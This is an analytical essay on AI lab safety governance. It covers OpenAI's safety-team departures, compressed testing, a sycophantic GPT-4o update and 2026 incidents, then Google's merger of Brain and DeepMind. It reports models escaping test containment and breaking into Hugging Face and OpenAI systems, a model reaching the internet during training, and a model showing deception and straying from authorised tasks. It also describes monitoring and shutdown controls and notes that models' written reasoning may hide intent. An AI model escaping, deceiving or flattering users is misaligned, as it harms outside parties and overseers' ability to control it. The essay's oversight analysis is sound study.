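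OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the 20%. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and argued that closely testing the models OpenAI was building should take priority over theoretical work on much later ones. According to Holmes, a reporter at The Information, OpenAI said it reorganised because it wanted these researchers inside its wider research division. This is reasonable, since safety researchers can influence a model more easily if they work with the people who train it. But it does not explain why the team had so little computing power while it existed. Holmes adds that the new structure appeared to give Altman more direct control.

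By August, John Schulman, another co-founder, had also left, as had at least seven other researchers named by Fortune (2024). In October, Miles Brundage left and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had led, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and other members joined various teams, according to Fortune (2024).

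Brundage had also faced obstacles to publishing research before he left OpenAI, and Fortune noted that he was not the first. Before the board crisis, Altman had confronted Helen Toner, then a board member, about a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

Everyone who gave this testimony had something to lose. In its exit agreements at the time, OpenAI threatened to take away departing staff's equity if they criticised the company, and Kahn's sources stayed anonymous partly for that reason. When the terms became public, Altman said that he had not known of the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and would change it. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

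### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the first major test of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had introduced in December 2023. The company's leaders set a May 2024 launch date, and three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the Post's story, as republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

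A member of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests took place within a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed for several weeks and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. But he recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

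OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

Fortune gave the testing time as nine days. Both figures probably describe different work from the testing OpenAI referred to when it said that more than 100 outside testers had access to GPT-4o over several months, which would explain the apparent conflict. Outsiders tried successive early versions, while the Preparedness team needed the nearly finished model for its own measurements, on which the release decision depended.

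Even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and nobody has shown that the shorter schedule caused testers to miss a dangerous ability. It is more worrying that OpenAI warned its Safety Advisory Group in advance that the group would have little time to study the results. The launch date therefore limited the review, even though OpenAI should have been willing to delay the launch because of it. The fallback plan reduced this problem, since the company could keep its date without releasing a version that had failed.

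### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing more generally. Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), said that OpenAI had once allowed months for the tests and now gave staff and outside testers just days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasted six months for GPT-4 with days for o3, and mentioned complaints about thinner testing and too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who called the approach reckless and said it was a time to be "more cautious, not less".

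The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023) independently supports the earlier figure, describing about 50 academics and other experts who tested GPT-4 over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Four days after the report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a related reason: advances in reasoning sometimes let the company improve a model without a major new training run, so releases came more often. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the reduction, a spokesperson pointed to the same framework.

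The six months for GPT-4 and the few days for o3 are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 was a large step into unfamiliar territory and OpenAI used the months before its launch to improve the model as well as test it. By 2025, staff had ready-made tests and experience with o3's predecessors. Automation saves time when testers already know what to look for, but finding unexpected problems depends more on people having time to explore, which a schedule of a few days would cut most. The testers' complaints are also hard to explain if the only change was better software.

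At the same time, OpenAI was changing who led this work. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months and was in practice running all the governance of these tests. A former employee said that safety procedures were "very siloed" even inside the company, which made it hard to find out what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise and who was responsible. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. The 2025 framework partly remedies this by letting employees request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendations.

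In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a model that users could download and run themselves, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. He had a special reason for caution, since the company could not take such a model back once it was released. The model came out in August.

### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

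During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a chat model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favour flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

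The update then went through the company's usual checks, which gave mixed signals:

| Check | What reviewers had before the launch |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
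| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |
| Safety tests | Aimed mostly at direct harm by malicious users |

Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but neither had become part of the release process. The expert testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, so the decision-makers had to weigh their vague unease against two sets of favourable numbers. They relied on the numbers, which OpenAI calls "the wrong call".

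The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured approval through thumbs-up ratings and direct preferences, and the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trial. The hands-on testers were the only reviewers whose judgement did not depend on a score, and they had no clear power to stop the launch. Like the Thiokol engineers before the Challenger launch, they had a concern but no proof, although the danger was far smaller and the testers' warning much less specific.

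OpenAI's staff saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. OpenAI could fix the fault within days because the model ran on its own servers, which counts in favour of its policy of iterative deployment. But hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, some for personal advice. A wider trial with volunteers might have found the problem at much less risk.

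The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that reviewers had received a warning. It promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and flattery as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes try new versions on volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The promise to act on testers' impressions is the most important and the hardest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI would have to disclose launches it had stopped for this reason.

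### The board's committee and the clause about rivals

The flattery update fell largely outside the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applies to small updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. The revision had also removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities for which OpenAI must test, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics had attacked this change. OpenAI said that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users and for model behaviour. Flattery and political persuasion differ, but both concern a model's influence over people, and within days OpenAI admitted that its other procedures for behaviour were less robust.

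The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the executives who apply the framework. OpenAI created it in late May 2024, shortly after disbanding the Superalignment team. Altman was an original member, so he helped oversee decisions he was responsible for. He left in September 2024, and the committee became a group of independent directors led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns had been addressed. The 2025 framework describes the committee's role more modestly and leaves the power to reverse a decision with the full board.

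When OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general specified that the committee could require OpenAI to halt a release. This gives the committee considerable formal power, and its independence from the chief executive improves on the first version. But OpenAI announced no case in 2024 or 2025 in which the committee had stopped a launch, and its directors, who meet from time to time, depend on managers to tell them when a decision needs attention.

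The most disputed part of the 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area of dangerous abilities if another company releases a system with such abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

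The clause has a sensible rationale. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same help, and may inconvenience people who defend computer networks. A company that states its conditions beforehand is also easier to hold to account than one that quietly relaxes its rules.

But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met these conditions. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remain "more protective" with weak ones. Other companies could reason the same way, each making a change that seemed harmless given what the others had done, until all of them were less careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race describes that kind of pressure. OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective than the rival in order to avoid such a race. The requirement would slow the decline in safeguards,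 but each company could still weaken its own.

Competitors also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models as part of its evidence for any launch. Under the framework, OpenAI should publicly announce when it invokes the special clause, but it does not have to announce when the group considers this risk in an ordinary review. OpenAI did not announce any use of the clause in 2025.

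### Code red

Competition from Google changed OpenAI's priorities at the end of 2025. Gemini 3, which Google released in November, beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. In a memo in early December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, The Wall Street Journal and The Information reported. He postponed work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, and encouraged staff to move temporarily to ChatGPT.

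OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, said that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week. The projects Altman is known to have postponed were commercial, so the code red alone is not evidence that OpenAI cut its safety tests. But the Journal also reported that the memo called for "better use of user signals" to make ChatGPT more popular. Eight months earlier, a training signal based on users' ratings had helped make GPT-4o excessively flattering.

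## OpenAI in 2026: reorganisations, staff warnings and paused training

OpenAI reorganised itself nearly five times between January and mid-August 2026. The Financial Times reported that count on 15 August, and 龙 summarised its report in *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects a full year from recent results, rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August. Most of the increase came from GPT-5.6, a model then about five weeks old. OpenAI had expected to list its shares in 2026 but postponed this until 2027.

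Several senior executives left or stepped back. Fidji Simo, whom many saw as Altman's deputy, became a part-time adviser in July after sick leave. In August Brockman told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, by phone that she would be leaving the company after eight months, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. The Financial Times reported that some executives had moved into new or loosely defined jobs shortly before they left.

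OpenAI also lost safety leaders. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four who had recently left by 18 August: Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, who stayed less than a year; Joshua Achiam, chief futurist and former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal. In spring 2025, Agarwal was leading the Safety Advisory Group, the panel that advises on launches.

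These departures are weak evidence of a quarrel over safety. OpenAI had just bought back nearly $7 billion of shares from its staff, some of whom received more than $10 million. Two people told the Financial Times that employees were exhausted and discouraged, and that some saw the buyback as a chance to leave. A large shareholder called the changes ordinary tidying before a stock market listing and attributed some departures to poor health. OpenAI said it was moving at extraordinary speed and did not fear organisational change. Still, the company lost much of its knowledge of how earlier safety reviews had worked, in a year when it needed that knowledge. One person familiar with the company described a lingering fear of not being ready.

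### The Hugging Face incident and the warnings before it

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic's models also got into outside systems during tests that year.

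日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Most of the company's safety review came before a launch, so a model that would never launch could do harm without reaching the strictest part of the review. Tests of dangerous abilities are also risky and need strong containment, because testers give the model good tools and weak safeguards.

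In August, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on large reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools. OpenAI did not say there how closely anyone had been watching the July test, but it has since made monitoring compulsory for evaluations of this kind.

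OpenAI's staff began treating the matter as a security incident on 5 July, the day after an internal service failed. If the Financial Times' figure of five weeks is right, the company released GPT-5.6 about a week later. It would then have had to divide its attention between an investigation and a major launch in the same fortnight. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser, and the non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in its account of 26 August.

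Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests or doing enough to secure them, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026). Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Straits Times reprinted the story with a machine-written summary, which includes OpenAI's response that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. According to the summary, independent researchers also found several security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed.

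The emails are unusually good evidence, because the employees wrote them before anyone knew what would happen and the newspaper's reporters saw them. OpenAI's admission in August that its monitoring had gaps supports the employees' complaint. But the emails do not prove that the monitoring they wanted would have stopped the July incident. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and a reporter looking back after an accident will naturally pick out the ones that came true.

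The executives' reply is a clear example of production pressure, since they gave the release date as the reason to keep the tests moving. It fits Vaughan's structural secrecy less well, because the warning reached the executives and they went ahead anyway.

### What happened to the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophic harm and worked on ways to prevent it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report in The Next Web on 17 August, and OpenAI disputed the story the next day. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article and conceded that it should have asked for comment first.

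| | Financial Times | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | Yes: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" |
| Who does its work? | Senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks | Separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself |
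| Who oversees all of it? | Constantin, retelling the report, writes that no single team now has the whole picture | Saachi Jain, the head of safety, to whom all these leaders report |
| What became of the team's head? | Dylan Scandinaro now studies the safety of AI that improves itself | No answer in its statement to The Next Web |

Both sides therefore agree that the work continues and that OpenAI has divided it by subject among senior people, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists. OpenAI's statement named Jain but no head of the team, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as a team.

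Brockman said that stronger models needed stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI had reorganised to build research, safety and security more deeply into model development. The company had given much the same reason for dissolving the Superalignment team in 2024. The argument is fair, especially after an incident that began in a research environment.

The drawback is that some dangers involve more than one subject. A model that is fairly good at both cyberattacks and improving itself may be more dangerous than either score alone would indicate, and somebody has to notice the combination. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can do that if the separate leaders tell them enough. The reorganisation came too late to have caused the July incident, but it moved responsibilities around while the company was still investigating it.

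### The August slowdown

On 7 August OpenAI told a reporter that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The company would slow Astra's development, expand its tests and pause any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

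The 2025 version of the framework had a large part in this decision. It requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI acted on the possibility that Astra was at that level rather than waiting for proof, and did not announce that the model had reached it until 1 September. The rule slowed work on Astra, which Kokotajlo had complained the review procedures of 2022 rarely did.

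The July incident, in which Astra played no part, had already slowed other work. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models on its research computers from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. Michael Dalton, a member of the technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference in early August that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

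The Trump administration was designing a process for evaluating models before release, and in June it had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. But a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the Astra delay, so there is no sign that the government demanded it.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and tested them by attacking them. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and many Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure systems. Safety work and alignment work, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, moved to those systems first. The Superalignment team, by contrast, had struggled to get computing power.

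OpenAI also described a new monitoring system. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use to produce their output.

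A known weakness of reading a model's reasoning is that what it writes down may not reflect what it is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research on this by Anthropic and others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

No published rule called for the two-week pause, which OpenAI attributed to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company told reporters that the measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve and not simply a reaction to the incident. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if abilities outran safety work, and he told a newsletter that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of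 misalignment". These explanations may be true, but the incident probably determined the timing, because the measures concentrate on isolation and monitoring, which had failed in July.

Pressure from staff may also have contributed to the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. That is an outsider's guess, but many employees also signed a public statement supporting a slowdown. Helen Toner, who had clashed with Altman as a board member, called the pause a positive sign.

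Competition gave OpenAI a reason not to slow down. Anthropic's revenue had overtaken OpenAI's, and Anthropic had just said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. The model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict less caution from a company in OpenAI's position, so the slowdown counts against a simple reading of it. OpenAI said the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But smaller training runs continued throughout, and a two-week pause is a small delay in a project that lasts months.

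### A second pause and a cancelled launch

On 20 September a model in training got outside its environment again. During a search exercise, it sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, found the cause, and added two independent layers of blocking.

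An incident clearly drove this pause. OpenAI also responded better than in July, when staff reacted only after an internal service failed. But two and a half hours is much longer than the 30 minutes the company had allowed in August for ruling out a false alarm. That limit applied to likely breaches of a critical boundary, so either staff missed it or, eleven weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was treating unauthorised internet access by a frontier model as less than critical.

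The pause was still in force on 28 September, when Reuters, following The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of a test result, but the public cannot see which rule it applied. The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, whereas Astra failed on its behaviour. In May 2025, after an update made its model flatter users, OpenAI had promised to let behavioural problems block a launch. The cancellation gives outsiders evidence they needed to check that promise. It also suggests that Jain had some influence after OpenAI concentrated safety work under her, whatever became of the Preparedness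 team.

Outside pressure is harder to rule out. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by late September, and another public failure would have been very expensive before a stock market listing. A company can cancel a launch both because the model failed its tests and because the timing is bad. The delay was fairly short. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

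### Robinson's case against iterative deployment

On 3 October *The Atlantic* published David Robinson's essay on why he had resigned, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) carries a Reuters account of the essay.

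Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment. He argued that AI abilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, so each round of trial and error carries more risk than the last. He wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, with more safety expertise and research before companies build more capable systems. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs.

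OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It could point to three examples from the previous two months.

OpenAI had made a fuller case for its approach in July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. A few employees had been using a model that could work on one problem for a long time, and it failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers must also watch it in use and be able to pause it.

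That conclusion is hard to dispute, but the example involved a few employees who could report a fault and a company that could withdraw the model at once. The example supports a careful staged release better than a wide one. Iterative deployment works when the first failures are small and affect people who have some idea of the risk, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

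OpenAI and Robinson disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Five days before his essay appeared, OpenAI had itself called for safety documentation during training. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about a system's risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The two differ mainly over what a company should do until it can make such an argument well. Robinson would put safety research ahead of building more capable models, while OpenAI would keep building them with several layers of protection and stop when something goes wrong.

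Robinson oversaw the safety reports, so he knew better than almost anyone how much time and care went into them. His view of the culture as a whole is a judgement, though, and the people who stayed may see it differently.

### Three dismissals and a retreat

By 1 October, two days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three replied about a week later with an open letter, which OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

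All three worked on questions central to the year's events. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He had also been trying to find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, a serious problem because the company relies on such monitoring. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases. Balesni took part in the Hugging Face investigation and worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to inspection.

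Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He answered that talking to METR was his job and said he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The researchers called the stated grounds pretexts and feared that OpenAI might retreat from a recent safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

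OpenAI denied this. It said that its investigation had found violations of clear policies, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it had not abandoned the commitment. It did not say publicly what each person had shared or with whom. A company may have good reasons to withhold such details, including privacy and protecting the secrets, but without them outsiders cannot judge whether the rules were clear or the penalty proportionate.

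In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They also argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now a reason for sudden dismissal, their former colleagues cannot know what is allowed, and safety staff will share less with outside experts even when sharing is permissible. This could happen even if all three did break a rule. Kroll and colleagues likewise found that critics inside an organisation need protection from retaliation, and employees who suspect retaliation may stop raising concerns whether or not it took place.

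The letter also contains evidence in OpenAI's favour. It says that until that week employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to draw on independent organisations. The two employees who emailed executives before July had also been able to speak up, but they had no way to make anyone act.

OpenAI kept its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company. The trial with METR and three other organisations began in November, and OpenAI's protocols for it cover discussions between assessors and employees. These written rules should help both sides know what an employee may tell an assessor, which was the subject of the dispute over Korbak.

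Larger groups of staff had more power than individuals. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes Brockman's retreat using internal Slack messages. On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had given employees a preview of a company blog post on AI policy and politics. The dispute seems to have been about the company's political position rather than a model's release, so it does not prove that employees could stop a launch. It is consistent with the staff revolt that helped bring Altman back in November 2023. OpenAI depends on staff it cannot easily replace, but this gives them influence only when many object together.

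### New rules in November

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which extends the safety review to the stages where the year's failures had occurred. Before each new stage, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards, and it may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is not good enough. OpenAI also reports that it has introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

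The largest changes are in research. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI concluded it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training, so it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so staff can find weaknesses first. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do in research and in staff use.

A central system called the Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the computers that run the models, so it can stop an experiment even if the researcher forgot to build in a stop button. If the Control Room fails, the models in frontier research stop too. The system would help prevent a delay like the two and a half hours on 20 September if staff had trouble switching the work off, but it would make little difference if they spent most of that time deciding whether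 to do so.

OpenAI attributes the tighter requirements to the Hugging Face incident. By Barkett and colleagues' test, it was learning rather than drifting in the second half of 2026, because its main changes followed an incident or a worrying test result, and most of them slowed it down. But it made changes resembling what two of its employees had requested months earlier only after a break-in at another company.

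Safety cases could help with that problem because they require the people who want to continue a training run to argue first that it is safe enough. The two employees instead had to persuade executives that the tests were unsafe, much as the Thiokol engineers had to prove that Challenger should not fly. The Safety Advisory Group may examine such decisions and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them, but OpenAI still writes the argument, sets the standard and judges whether the argument meets it.

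## Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind and its effect on research

Until April 2023, Google had two large AI research groups. Google Brain, which Jeff Dean co-founded in 2011, was part of the company's research division and worked mainly in Silicon Valley. Demis Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 but kept it in London. Gizmodo noted when the groups merged that they had different specialities. Researchers on the Google side had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. DeepMind was known for AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

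### How the two groups worked

Brain left the choice of projects largely to its researchers. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that basically everyone at Brain had one credit for computer chips, and that people could pool their credits. A large experiment therefore needed several researchers who believed in it, and anyone whose idea failed could put their credit into something else. Some of Brain's work saved Google money by making models cheaper to train. But Google also paid hundreds of people to do pure research, according to a blog essay, Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?*

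DeepMind's projects had more direction from above. Hassabis, who used to make video games, borrowed that industry's idea of a "strike team", which works on shared code towards a defined result. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) describes the method in its summary of an interview with Mallaby, his biographer. Mallaby told Axios in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists pursue distant goals without worrying much about revenue.

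By 2022 the two groups were duplicating each other's work, as Dean told the podcast Latent Space in February 2026. Brain was building large language models, other teams in Brain and Google Research were building models that handled images as well as text, and DeepMind had its own models, Chinchilla and Flamingo. Each effort had only some of Google's chips and best people. A former OpenAI executive who had moved to Google thought that OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one project while Google gave everyone a quota, and Dean somewhat agreed. In a one-page memo, he wrote that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources" and proposed a single model. That model became Gemini, a name he chose partly because the two organisations were like twins.

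Dean describes wasted effort more than hostility, and there is less evidence that the groups fought over credit. But they had separate leaders and model families, so one group's success did little for the other's reputation. A quota system also gave people little reason to drop a project when colleagues on another continent were doing something similar.

DeepMind's leaders had also spent years negotiating for more distance from Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like that of a non-profit. The Wall Street Journal reported that they did not think a single corporation should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. DeepMind had therefore failed, two years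 before the merger, to put a legal barrier between its research and Google's commercial plans.

### The merger and the 2024 consolidation

Before ChatGPT existed, Google had an internal chatbot called Meena, which employees chatted with over lunch during the pandemic. Dean told Patel that Google held such models back because they got facts wrong and might say offensive things. He said the company judged them as it would a search engine and did not fully appreciate how useful they could be for other tasks, such as writing a note to a vet. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red".

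Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the merger on 20 April 2023. He wrote that "one focused team" backed by Google's computing resources would make much faster progress and help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told his staff that they needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how they made decisions. Dean's account of the duplicated models supports the argument about speed. Neither executive explained how the merger would make the models safer, although a single chain of command can at least make it clearer who is responsible for them.

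Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, which Pichai called an "elevated role", but two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love (2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*) that he was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had started DeepMind's deep learning team, led a new board to oversee the unit's research. The rest of Google Research stayed separate under James Manyika.

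Alphabet, Google's parent company, used to list DeepMind among its "Other Bets", ventures with less immediate impact on the business. In February 2023, before the merger, it began counting DeepMind as a corporate cost because other parts of the company were using its technology. DeepMind therefore moved closer to Google's business, but the merger also gave its founder control of most of Google's important AI research, including Brain's.

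A year later, in his memo *Building for our AI future*, Pichai announced that all the remaining teams that built models would move into Google DeepMind, so that the work needing the most computing power would happen in one place and product divisions would know where to go for a model. Google Research kept computing systems, basic machine learning and algorithms, and applied science. Pichai also moved some of the staff responsible for AI safety closer to the people building the models. He ended the memo by telling employees that Google was a business, and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

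Google later also moved the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind so that new models could reach users faster, according to Google's *The AI opportunity*. The leaders who decided what researchers could publish were then also responsible for a consumer product whose reputation a paper might damage.

### Working on Gemini

Gemini's managers allocated chips mostly from the top down. Shazeer, who had left Google in 2021 and returned in 2024 to help lead Gemini, thought this had led to much more collaboration and made it less common for five groups to build the same thing. But he also thought it gave each of the hundreds of groups seeking chips a reason to tell managers that its work was going well and deserved more. Under Brain's system, it had been easier to admit that an idea was failing. Shazeer wanted a mixture of the two systems. He was talking about research ideas, but the same incentive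 could discourage a team from reporting a flaw in its part of a model.

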